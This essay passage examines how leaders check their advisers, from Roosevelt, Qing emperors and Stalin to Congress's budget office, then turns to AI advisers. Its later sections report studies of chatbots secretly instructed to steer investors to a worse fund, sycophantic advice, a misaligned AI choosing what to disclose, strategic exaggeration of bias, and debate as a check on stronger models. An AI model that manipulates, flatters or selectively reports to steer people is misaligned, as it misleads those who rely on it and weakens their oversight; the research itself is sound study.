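That is the closest these cases come to showing the effect of a leader's power to check. The aide could not tell what Roosevelt had already heard, so he took more trouble over everything. Roosevelt did not have to check every report to get this effect, but he had to catch people out often enough for them to expect to be caught.

Roosevelt used private emissaries in the same way, partly because he was paralysed from the waist down and relied on others to travel for him. In the summer of 1940 his official source on Britain was Joseph Kennedy, the ambassador in London, who doubted that the country could survive. In July Roosevelt sent William Donovan, a New York lawyer, to see for himself. Donovan reported that Britain would hold out, and in September Roosevelt gave it fifty old destroyers in return for bases. Donovan was right, but his trip was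 a weak test of Kennedy's view, because British officials who badly wanted American help arranged much of what he saw, and Roosevelt already leaned towards giving it.

Laurence Rees, interviewing the historian David Reynolds in *Roosevelt's use of information*, notes that many people at the time thought the White House shambolic, since only the president seemed to know what was going on. The drawback of keeping advisers uncertain about what the leader knows is that they also become uncertain about what he wants done.

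### The Qing emperors' secret letters

Provincial reports to China's Qing emperors passed through many offices, which caused delays and leaks. According to the National Palace Museum, the Kangxi emperor, who reigned until 1722, told trusted officials to add local news to the letters of greeting they sent him. These "palace memorials" came directly to him.

In 1707 Kangxi had one of the correspondents, a senior official named Wang Hongxu, secretly find out who was buying young people around Suzhou during an imperial tour. Wang named members of the emperor's own guard among the buyers, which would have been risky in a report that clerks read before it reached the emperor.

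Kangxi's successor, the Yongzheng emperor, allowed many more officials to write to him in this way. The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential* describes how he turned an informal way of gathering intelligence into a tool for increasing his power over the bureaucracy. The channel had bypassed the bureaucracy, but because an emperor could read only so many letters, a small group of ministers, the Grand Council, came to manage it as it grew. They understood that whoever controlled the flow of information could control decisions.

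The emperor's private correspondence with his governors could also carry falsehoods that he wanted to hear. In *Soulstealers* (1990), the historian Philip Kuhn reconstructs a panic of 1768 over sorcerers who supposedly stole people's souls by cutting off their hair. The Qianlong emperor was convinced there was a plot and used his private correspondence to rebuke governors who had found no culprits. The governors tortured suspects and sent him confessions. The case collapsed when senior ministers questioned the prisoners again and found that the stories did not hold up.

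### Stalin and the warnings of June 1941

Joseph Stalin had ample independent information about the German invasion that began on 22 June 1941. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Stalin received assessments from his military intelligence service and also read reports from the spies of a separate foreign intelligence service under Pavel Fitin. In the week before the attack, Fitin's service passed on a report that the invasion was imminent. Stalin wrote on it, with an obscenity, that the source was a "disinformer".

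Stalin had decided that Hitler would not attack until he had finished with Britain. Germany encouraged this belief with a deception campaign. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that the German troops in the east are there to escape British bombing, though some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine. Stalin responded to warnings of a German attack mainly by avoiding anything that might look like a provocation, and he let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep over Soviet territory.

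Some of Stalin's disbelief was reasonable. On 3 April, Churchill sent him a telegram, now in the Churchill Archives Centre, about German tank divisions moving from Romania to southern Poland. The information came from Enigma decrypts, but Churchill attributed it to a trusted agent. Britain, fighting Germany almost alone, would have wanted to alarm Stalin whether or not an attack was coming, so he could learn little from a warning he couldn't verify. The other evidence was also less clear than it looks now. Steury points out that some troop movements Murphy treats as warnings had other explanations. Jon Diamond quotes the British Chiefs of Staff, who had the decrypts, as thinking on 31 May that Germany would probably demand concessions before it attacked. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee didn't report that Hitler had decided to attack until 12 June.

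Stalin's own conduct did more lasting damage to his sources. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His replacement, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and his career flourished. Intelligence officers who had watched both careers had reason to put reports that agreed with Stalin first. Reading raw reports does not protect a leader from subordinates who choose which ones to send.

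### A second reading before the Iraq war

In 2002 the CIA and the other US intelligence agencies, the official source on whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, saw scattered contacts but little sign of cooperation. A few officials under Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, reviewed the agencies' reports and concluded that the ties were closer. They briefed the defense secretary in August, then the CIA director, and then senior White House staff in September. The White House briefing included a slide, not shown to the CIA director, that criticised how the agencies assessed information.

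The Pentagon's inspector general investigated at the request of Congress and reported in February 2007 that Feith's office had produced and circulated "alternative intelligence assessments" at odds with the consensus of the agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *IG Report on DoD Intel Office*, the inspector general judged this "inappropriate". DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007), a Defense Department news story, stressed that the inspector general had also found the work legal and authorised. In *Statement of Senator Carl Levin On the DOD Inspector General Report* (2007), Levin called the findings "a devastating condemnation". Feith's former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, rejected them in *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), arguing that policy officials had been questioning intelligence, as good consumers of it should.

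Questioning the agencies was a sound idea, since they were badly wrong that year. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found any stockpiles after the invasion. Feith's officials, however, re-examined the question of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda, on which the agencies' findings had disappointed those who favoured the war. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence of a working relationship between the two. Feith's officials did not give comparable scrutiny to the weapons estimate, which supported the case for war.

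### Testing a belief and confirming it

A source tests advice only if it could either support or contradict that advice, and the leader would hear the result in both cases. Butt's photographs, for example, might have shown that the bomber crews were right. The governors who sent Qianlong confessions fail this standard because he punished governors who reported otherwise.

A leader can also make an honest source less reliable by choosing when to consult it. Suppose a president hopes to find a link between two enemies and asks an agency that is right 80% of the time. If there is no link, the agency will wrongly report one 20% of the time. If he asks a second office, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, whenever the agency finds no link, and acts if either reports one, the chance that he acts on a link that does not exist rises to 20% + 80% × 20%, or 36%. A third such office, asked only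 when the first two find nothing, raises it to 49%. Whenever he acts, he can point to an honest report that supports his decision.

This rule also makes him less likely to miss a real link, so it can be sensible if missing one would be much worse than imagining one, but he needs to know that he is following it. If one report has found a link and another has contradicted it, a president who remembers only the last report will think he has evidence that is right 80% of the time. Sending every important claim for a second reading, welcome or not, avoids the problem.

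### Congress and its own experts

A leader's personal source of information rarely lasts after he leaves office. David Lloyd George also kept a team of private advisers as Britain's prime minister, and *Policy advice at No 10* (2017) explains that after he lost power in 1922, his successors were reluctant to be seen copying him. Lindemann's group closed when the government changed in 1945. A legislature can instead establish its source by law.

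Until the 1970s the US Congress depended largely on the president's budget office for estimates of what programmes would cost. In 1974, during a fight with Richard Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had approved, Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The CBO's estimates have often embarrassed the party in power. In 1994, when Democrats held both Congress and the White House, it calculated that Bill Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit over its first years, although the administration had promised a reduction. The plan failed that autumn, for many reasons besides its cost.

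Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, whose staff studied scientific questions at the request of congressional committees. In 1988 the office warned that the missile shield the Reagan administration was developing might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The office had about 140 staff and cost some $22 million a year when the new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Critics argued that its reports took too long and that members could get the same advice from other congressional agencies, universities or industry.

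Its supporters had trouble proving them wrong because much of the office's value, like that of the judge's unspent budget for inquiries, would have come from deterring claims that departments and contractors might otherwise have made. Other congressional agencies took over some of the work, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, set up a science and technology team in 2019.

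### Fewer staff, more borrowed bills

The same majority cut committee staff by about a third and stopped members of the House from pooling their office budgets to pay for shared research groups. According to research summarised in LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, the members who had led these groups became less effective lawmakers by several measures, even after allowing for seniority and for whether their party was in power. The research did not examine whether they turned to lobbyists instead.

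Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft model laws together. Legislators paid $50 a year to belong, while companies paid thousands. Membership gave legislators finished bills, expert witnesses for hearings and answers to research questions, often within hours.

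He combined a leaked ALEC list of the model bills each state enacted in 1995 with a survey of legislators from the same year. The list covered 231 enactments in 49 states, with a median of three per state. He then estimated how the number of enactments varied with how legislators spent their time, how well funded they were, and their politics, holding the other factors constant.

| Comparison between states | Predicted number of ALEC bills enacted |
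|---|---|
| Legislators spend least time on policy / most time | 14 / about 2 |
| Most conservative government / most liberal | 8 / 3 |
| Most legislators with business backers / with union backers | 6 / 3 |

(Time not spent on policy went to campaigning, helping constituents and local projects.)

Legislatures with higher pay, longer sessions and bigger budgets passed fewer ALEC bills. The estimated gap between the best and worst resourced legislatures was eleven bills for the most conservative state and three for the most liberal, though the gap of three was too small to distinguish from chance. In the ten states with usable records on individual legislators, junior members without leadership posts were more likely to sponsor ALEC bills.

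Lack of staff therefore seems to matter most when a lobby offers something legislators already want. Hertel-Fernandez builds on a theory by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, in which lobbyists mostly do their allies' work for them and seldom convert opponents. A busy conservative legislator who takes a ready-made bill may get roughly the law she would have written herself, but she is less likely to be warned about a clause that a company added for its own benefit.

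The study covers one year and cannot show that thin resources caused the borrowing, because states that fund their legislatures poorly may differ in other ways. ALEC also had a reason to list as many successes as it could. The political scientist Lynda Powell instead expects interest groups to have more influence in well-funded legislatures, where a seat is worth more and campaigns cost more. Both could be true, since her argument is about donations and the study's is about expertise. Brown and Garlick (2023) cite Opheim (1991) to support the view that legislators who are short of time defer more to lobbyists.

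### Alexander George's managed debate

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that presidents get independent checks from their existing advisers by organising the disagreement that already exists among departments. Under his proposal, the president would make sure that somebody argues for each serious option, and would give extra help to advocates who have less staff, information or influence than their opponents. The president would also have someone watch for breakdowns in the process and correct them before they affect his choice.

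George listed nine such breakdowns. In one, advisers settle their differences in private and give the president a unanimous recommendation. In another, the president depends on a single channel of information. In a third, only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions. The inspector general's account of 2002 describes a similar problem, although in that case a rival channel avoided open debate with the agencies it was contradicting.

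Multiple advocacy needs someone to run it, unlike Roosevelt's frequent practice of simply letting advisers fight. George called that person the custodian, a role that falls naturally to the national security adviser. The custodian has to be neutral, but according to Good Authority, Washington has few truly honest brokers. Moens's *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* examines the idea in the Carter years, when the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was also one of the strongest advocates.

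I. M. Destler (1972) replied in the same journal on the limits and drawbacks of the proposal. Debate takes up the president's scarce time, and a president may not want opponents of his policy to get extra staff. Thirty years later George returned to the subject as co-author of *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which treats destructive conflict and excessive agreement among advisers as equal dangers. It also reviews research on a simpler substitute, appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan whatever he thinks of it. This helps somewhat but is hard to do well, because a colleague who is only playing a part is easier to dismiss than one who believes what he is arguing.

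Multiple advocacy relies on advisers having different interests and different evidence, as do the formal models in which opposed advisers correct each other. If every department's analysts have drawn on the same flawed report, a well-run debate will not reveal the flaw. The scheme also cannot protect a leader from himself, because he appoints the custodian. Stalin, for example, could have heard his competing intelligence services argue whenever he liked.

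### How far the famous cases can be trusted

Historians write about Churchill's decrypts because Britain won and about Stalin's because he was disastrously wrong. Nobody has counted the leaders whose private sources made no difference. Cases chosen for their outcomes can show how a source helped or failed, but not how often either happens.

Hindsight also changes how the evidence looks. After the invasion, every report of troops moving east looked like a warning, and reports that the troops were there to threaten or to bluff looked like noise. A leader who had acted on all the alarming reports he received would have mobilised several times for attacks that never came, but such false alarms are much harder to find in the archives.

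A source's reputation also depends on who used it. Churchill relied on a decrypt when he pressed Wavell into attacks that failed, and a less successful prime minister might be remembered for overestimating how well he knew the enemy's thinking. His generals' victory at Medenine depended on decrypts too.

Hertel-Fernandez's study of the states avoids part of this problem because it covers every state with a legislature in session instead of selecting scandals. A researcher could do the same for leaders by listing all the major decisions a government faced over several years, however they turned out, and recording whether the leader had a source outside the official channel before each one. Closed files make that difficult for recent governments, but it would be feasible for Churchill's, whose Statistical Section left dated minutes to the prime minister, many of them on questions that never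 became famous.

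## Whether independent information keeps its value against a far better-informed AI adviser

Churchill's economists could challenge the air force's claims because they understood the evidence about as well as the air force did. An official who consults an AI system may find that it knows far more about her subject than anyone on her staff, and her own sources may then hardly seem worth keeping.

Suppose a decision-maker has to set an agency's budget. Her own estimate of the right figure is typically off by 20 million, and the AI system's by 1 million. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two gives her estimate a weight of 1²/(1² + 20²), or 1/401. Including it lowers her expected squared error by about 0.25 per cent compared with using the AI's estimate alone.

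Her evidence may lose even that small weight in a conversation, because an adviser who knows more can usually offer a reason why it misled her. Jones and colleagues had an AI assistant contradict students on a question they had answered correctly and were, on average, 95% sure of. When students saw only a single line stating that the assistant gave the other answer, 17% switched to it. When they discussed the question with the assistant for up to five minutes, 42% switched. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that chatbots change political opinions largely by supplying a lot of information quickly, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. To answer such an adviser, a decision-maker with one survey of her own would have to check many claims.

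### Two funds, one of them always better

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with an investment choice that had a definite right answer. Each investor first decided how much of a 100-unit income to pay into an index fund in each of six periods. She then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Whatever the index does, the first provider is better for payments of 66 units or less, and the second is better for larger ones. With payments of 45, for example, the first leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units of each payment, before gains or losses on the index, and the second leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8.

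Among investors who chose alone, 63.7% picked the better provider. Others could message a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. When the researchers simply asked the model which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time.

In a second version, the chatbot came from the investor's "bank", and she knew that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on her choice. In the remaining groups, the adviser was a person on commission, and investors knew this. The table shows how many investors chose the better provider.

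| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the "bank", interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the first chatbot raised the share of right choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. The chatbots influenced investors significantly more than ordinary people did, whether they promoted the better provider or the worse one. The comparison with financial advisers is less certain because only 200 investors met one. When chatbots and advisers both promoted the worse provider, the difference between their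 effects could be due to chance.

Human and AI advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors and mostly used the same kind of argument, about fees. The AI's messages scored higher when another run of GPT-5 mini rated them for persuasiveness, but the experiment can't separate the effect of argument quality from the effect of the AI label. Jones and colleagues also found a gap when they put decision-makers in touch with either GPT-5 or another participant without telling them which. People ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. In the last round, human advisers won 65% of disagreements when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the AI won 78% and 63%. Arguing for a wrong answer seemed to reduce the AI's success less (by 15 points, against 32 for humans), though that difference could be due to chance.

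The investment results also show how often an adviser's aims must match the decision-maker's for her to gain from listening. An investor who couldn't tell which provider the chatbot favoured would do better with it than alone only if it promoted the right one more than about 56% of the time (34.4 + 52.8q = 63.7, where q is that share). Investors who put 67 units or more into the fund chose correctly 87.7% of the time on their own. That rose to 95.0% when the chatbot promoted the right provider and fell to 48.4% when it promoted the wrong one, so they would gain only if it promoted the right one more than about 84% of the time. Decision-makers with good judgement of their own need a more trustworthy adviser, but many of these investors gave up their own judgement and followed the chatbot to the wrong provider.

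It is unclear how much they really knew. Among investors who put in less, 72% of those without advice picked the low management fee, which was the wrong choice for them. Many people in both groups were probably just comparing the percentages, and it is easier to argue someone out of a rule of thumb than out of an understanding of the calculation.

### How far prior knowledge protects people

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience therefore helped radiologists resist bad advice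 more than it helped them read the scans, though the very experienced ones still misrated more than half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions.

How the advice is presented also affects how often people follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors followed a wrong AI diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the model's standard answer or its step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time when they saw a list of possible diagnoses. A list looks balanced, which may be why fewer doctors overruled it.

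Confidence also protects people from persuasion. In Jones and colleagues' second and third experiments, the odds that the assistant would win a disagreement fell by about a quarter for every extra 10 points of initial confidence. But the students were also confident about many wrong answers, and their confidence made them less likely to give those up.

Warnings about AI persuasion have had mixed results. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that five AI models could all steer shoppers to sponsored products at rates well above the 20% expected by chance. Greubel and colleagues cite the study as showing that explicit sponsorship labels did not significantly reduce this effect. But in politics, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade cut its effect by 6.8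 points on average, with estimated reductions on all 60 policy issues. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 people in total, that even a general warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade gave some protection.

The difference may be that a person can discount advice only if she knows which way it is biased. Someone talking to a chatbot about a policy soon sees which position it is arguing for. Greubel's investors knew that the bank had a stake in their choice but not which provider would earn it the bonus, so they could not tell which way to adjust.

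An independent source doesn't always teach people more than a chatbot does. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes an experiment where people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups' knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more persuasive. This is reassuring about chatbots that argue a case, but it doesn't cover a chatbot with a reason to mislead people about the facts they are researching.

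### Why the weight on a weak signal need not vanish

The budget calculation at the start of this section assumed that the AI system's only fault was error. Error shrinks as the system learns more, but bias does not shrink in the same way. The following example is not from any of the papers cited here.

An adviser knows the state exactly and reports it plus a bias. The decision-maker doesn't know the bias. She thinks it could go either way, with a standard deviation of B. Her own evidence is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of S. If she has no other information, the best weight on her own evidence is

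B²/(B² + S²),

and the rest goes on the adviser's report. The table uses S = 20.

| Adviser's typical bias, B | Best weight on her own evidence | Typical error if she simply follows the adviser | Typical error if she combines the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |

If the adviser also makes honest mistakes, with a standard deviation of K, then B² + K² replaces B². As the adviser learns more, K falls toward zero and the weight on her own evidence falls too, but no lower than B²/(B² + S²), which is 0.2 at B = 10. So she needs an estimate of how far the adviser's aims might differ from hers, and evidence about its knowledge won't provide one. With a single adviser, the weight of about a third that Liu and Sinchaisri's participants kept on their own first guess would be right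 for someone whose own error is about 1.4 times the adviser's typical bias.

These weights assume that the adviser doesn't react to them, but a strategic adviser would. If it expects her to give her own evidence a weight of 0.2, it can add 1.25 times its bias to its report and get exactly the action it wants on average. She would then trust it less, and it would exaggerate more. With B = 10 and S = 20, they reach equilibrium when the adviser doubles its bias and she weights the two sources equally. Her decision then contains the adviser's whole bias plus half of her own error. Her typical error is 14.1, compared with 10 if she had no evidence, so she loses out much as the mayor did to her engineer.

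Whether an AI adviser would behave like this depends on where its bias comes from. If training has given it a fixed bias, it will make the same report whatever the decision-maker knows, and the table applies. If its developer trains it on users' responses, it could learn to exaggerate to people who discount its advice, even if nobody intends that.

### What a weak signal shows over many decisions

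Evidence too weak to settle any one decision can still reveal the adviser's bias over many decisions. Suppose the official records the gap between the adviser's figure and her own in every case. The adviser's bias is always 10, and her own errors, with a standard deviation of 20, are unrelated from case to case. She learns almost nothing about the bias from a single case. Over 16 cases, the average gap has a standard error of 20/√16, or 5, so a bias of 10 is two standard errors from zero. If she flags the adviser only when the average gap exceeds two standard errors, she will detect this bias about half the time after 16 cases, and about nine times in ten after 43.

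Averaging over many cases also separates a tilt from random mistakes, because only the random mistakes cancel out. People find this distinction hard to make from memory. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had seen their assistant give four wrong answers knew that it was often wrong, but they thought it was about equally likely that it was making mistakes and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. Averaging can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a tilt, but both need the same correction.

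The method works badly against an adviser that is honest most of the time. Suppose the adviser adds a bias of 10 only in the one case in 20 that it most wants to influence. Its average bias is then 0.5, and the decision-maker would need 6,400 cases for that average to be two standard errors from zero. If she knew which cases to check, she would need only 16 of them, but it would take about 320 decisions to encounter that many. Some decisions, such as whether to go to war, may come up only once in her career.

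The decision-maker's evidence must be independent of the AI adviser. If her staff drafted their estimate with the same AI system, it would differ little from the adviser's, however biased the system was. She also has to keep gathering evidence that hardly affects the current decision, because the record of her estimates is worth more than the sum of what each adds to its own decision. Good advice tends to crowd out this effort.

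### Her own knowledge as a floor

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a misaligned AI with perfect knowledge can improve someone's decisions. The decision-maker answers a set of yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI knows all the right answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. As in the courtroom example, it commits to a disclosure rule that she knows.

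On average, the decision-maker can't do worse with the AI than she would alone, because she can always ignore it. If the questions are unrelated, she can't do better either. Suppose she is judging ten grant applications, each with a 30% chance of deserving money, and the AI knows which ones do. Alone, she would reject all ten and, on average, judge seven correctly. On average, the AI's best rule recommends the three good ones and three of the bad ones. She approves those six and again judges seven correctly. If her office first did research, also open to the AI, that let her judge eight correctly alone, she would judge eight correctly with the AI too, so all of the improvement would come from the research.

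The AI can help a decision-maker when the questions are related, because evidence that makes one application look good may count against another, so the AI can't get all the approvals it wants without revealing some information. In the main example, she would get an average of 3.1 of six questions right alone and 3.9 with the AI. The AI gets her to say yes to an average of 5 of the six, compared with the 5.8 it could get if the questions were unrelated.

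Yachbes and Tardos also prove that the AI's best rule removes at most half of the errors she would make alone, so she could get at most 8.5 of the ten applications right. The proof uses a crude rule that is always available to the AI. The AI draws a random set of answers from her existing beliefs and shows her that set and the true one without saying which is which. She is then willing to say yes wherever either set has a yes. The AI's best rule must get at least as many yeses as this one, and every undeserved yes is an error, so a minimum number of yeses implies a minimum number of errors. The true limit could be lower. The proof allows the AI to raise her score by a factor of at most 1.5, and in their example the AI raises it by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26.

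The minimum that an official's own information guarantees her depends on her knowing the AI's objective and how it selects what to reveal. The investors in Greubel's study didn't know this, and when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. An official's own knowledge protects her only if she is prepared to rely on it when she can't explain why her adviser disagrees with her.

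### Advisers that tell people what they would like to hear

An AI adviser may also tilt its advice towards what the person it advises would like to be true. In Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), the AI knows more than the person and does this because its objective includes both accuracy and how well off she believes she is. Someone who would like to hear that rent controls work, for instance, gets a more favourable account of them than the evidence supports.

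A user who understands that the AI tilts its advice towards her politics can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but she still learns less than she would from an honest adviser, because the AI's messages vary less with the facts. A user who doesn't understand this mistakes the flattery for evidence, and her beliefs move towards her politics. Better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice, probably because a message changes their beliefs less, so there is less to gain by flattering them.

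The mayor's survey had the opposite effect. Her engineer wanted to change her spending, and he stopped being honest because the survey made exaggeration safer for him. An adviser that wants her to feel well off has less reason to distort if her own evidence will keep her from changing her beliefs anyway. Whether an official's knowledge improves or worsens an AI system's advice may therefore depend on whether the system is trying to please her or to influence her decisions. Understanding the AI's motives is different from knowing the facts, though, and Egorov and Sonin find that more sophisticated users may interpret advice better but receive worse advice.

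They also find that the distortion does the most damage when a person's hopes and expectations differ, and suggest a test that uses this. Although a user can't change the facts, she can separately vary the preferences and beliefs she states to the AI, and work out from its answers how strongly they respond to the facts. An official could try this on questions she can't answer herself. The test would miss a bias that the system shows to everyone, such as a preference for its maker's products.

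Some flattery may do little harm in practice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that using a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarised. They suggest that the AI raised considerations people had neglected, and that this outweighed its tendency to agree with them. Participants may also have discounted the flattery.

### Answers that can be checked without matching knowledge

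A person can sometimes find out whether an adviser is right without knowing as much as the adviser. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Suppose an AI system produced a Lean proof, millions of lines long, of something mathematicians had been unable to prove. People would only have to make sure that the statement at the top was the one they cared about and then run the checker. They wouldn't have to follow the argument or trust the system or its maker.

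The judge who could order inquiries would need almost no effort to check the advice, despite a huge gap in knowledge. Ease of checking matters more for restraining an adviser than the size of that gap. The fund choice was also easy to check. An investor with a calculator could have compared 39.1 with 37.8 and ignored the chatbot's arguments. Greubel and colleagues suggest that regulators apply a similar test. Where two products offer the same benefits and one always pays less, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it can document something about the client that reverses the ranking.

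By contrast, no program can certify how far to raise a tax. The results arrive years later and only once, and a recession or an election may obscure them. The answer also depends partly on whose interests should count for more. Jones and colleagues note that some political matters never get a decisive answer, so people can't use them to learn how reliable an adviser is. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, the harder it is to corroborate an AI system's output independently, the more likely users are to defer to it.

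Much policy advice contains claims that an official can check, such as what a cited study found or whether the costs add up. These checks catch fabrications and mistakes but not selective reporting. The prosecutor's evidence would pass them because every test result he reported was genuine, yet the judge gained nothing from it. To detect selective reporting, an official has to know something about what the adviser left out. She can learn this from an independent source, even one with far less information overall than the adviser.

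### Judges who know less than the debaters

A less-informed judge might do better if a second AI system looked for faults in the first one's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could verify. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the problems by itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers, and a single critique produced nearly all of the improvement.

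In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges summarised the critic's objections, whereas successful judges had tested them, and they did much less checking of their own when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the same conditions hold where no program can verify the answer. Earlier debate experiments helped judges most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, which suggests that much of the benefit came from access to evidence.

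Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. They recruited judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

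The debate group started 10 points lower, so the 9-point gap at the end is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 16-point rise. Even then, these judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, since judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements reached that level.

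Weaker AI models made less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the correct general belief, debate raised its accuracy slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%. When they instructed it to hold the mistaken belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. An official who used a weaker model as the judge would therefore need to know what it already believed about the subject, and would need another source to check whether that belief was true.
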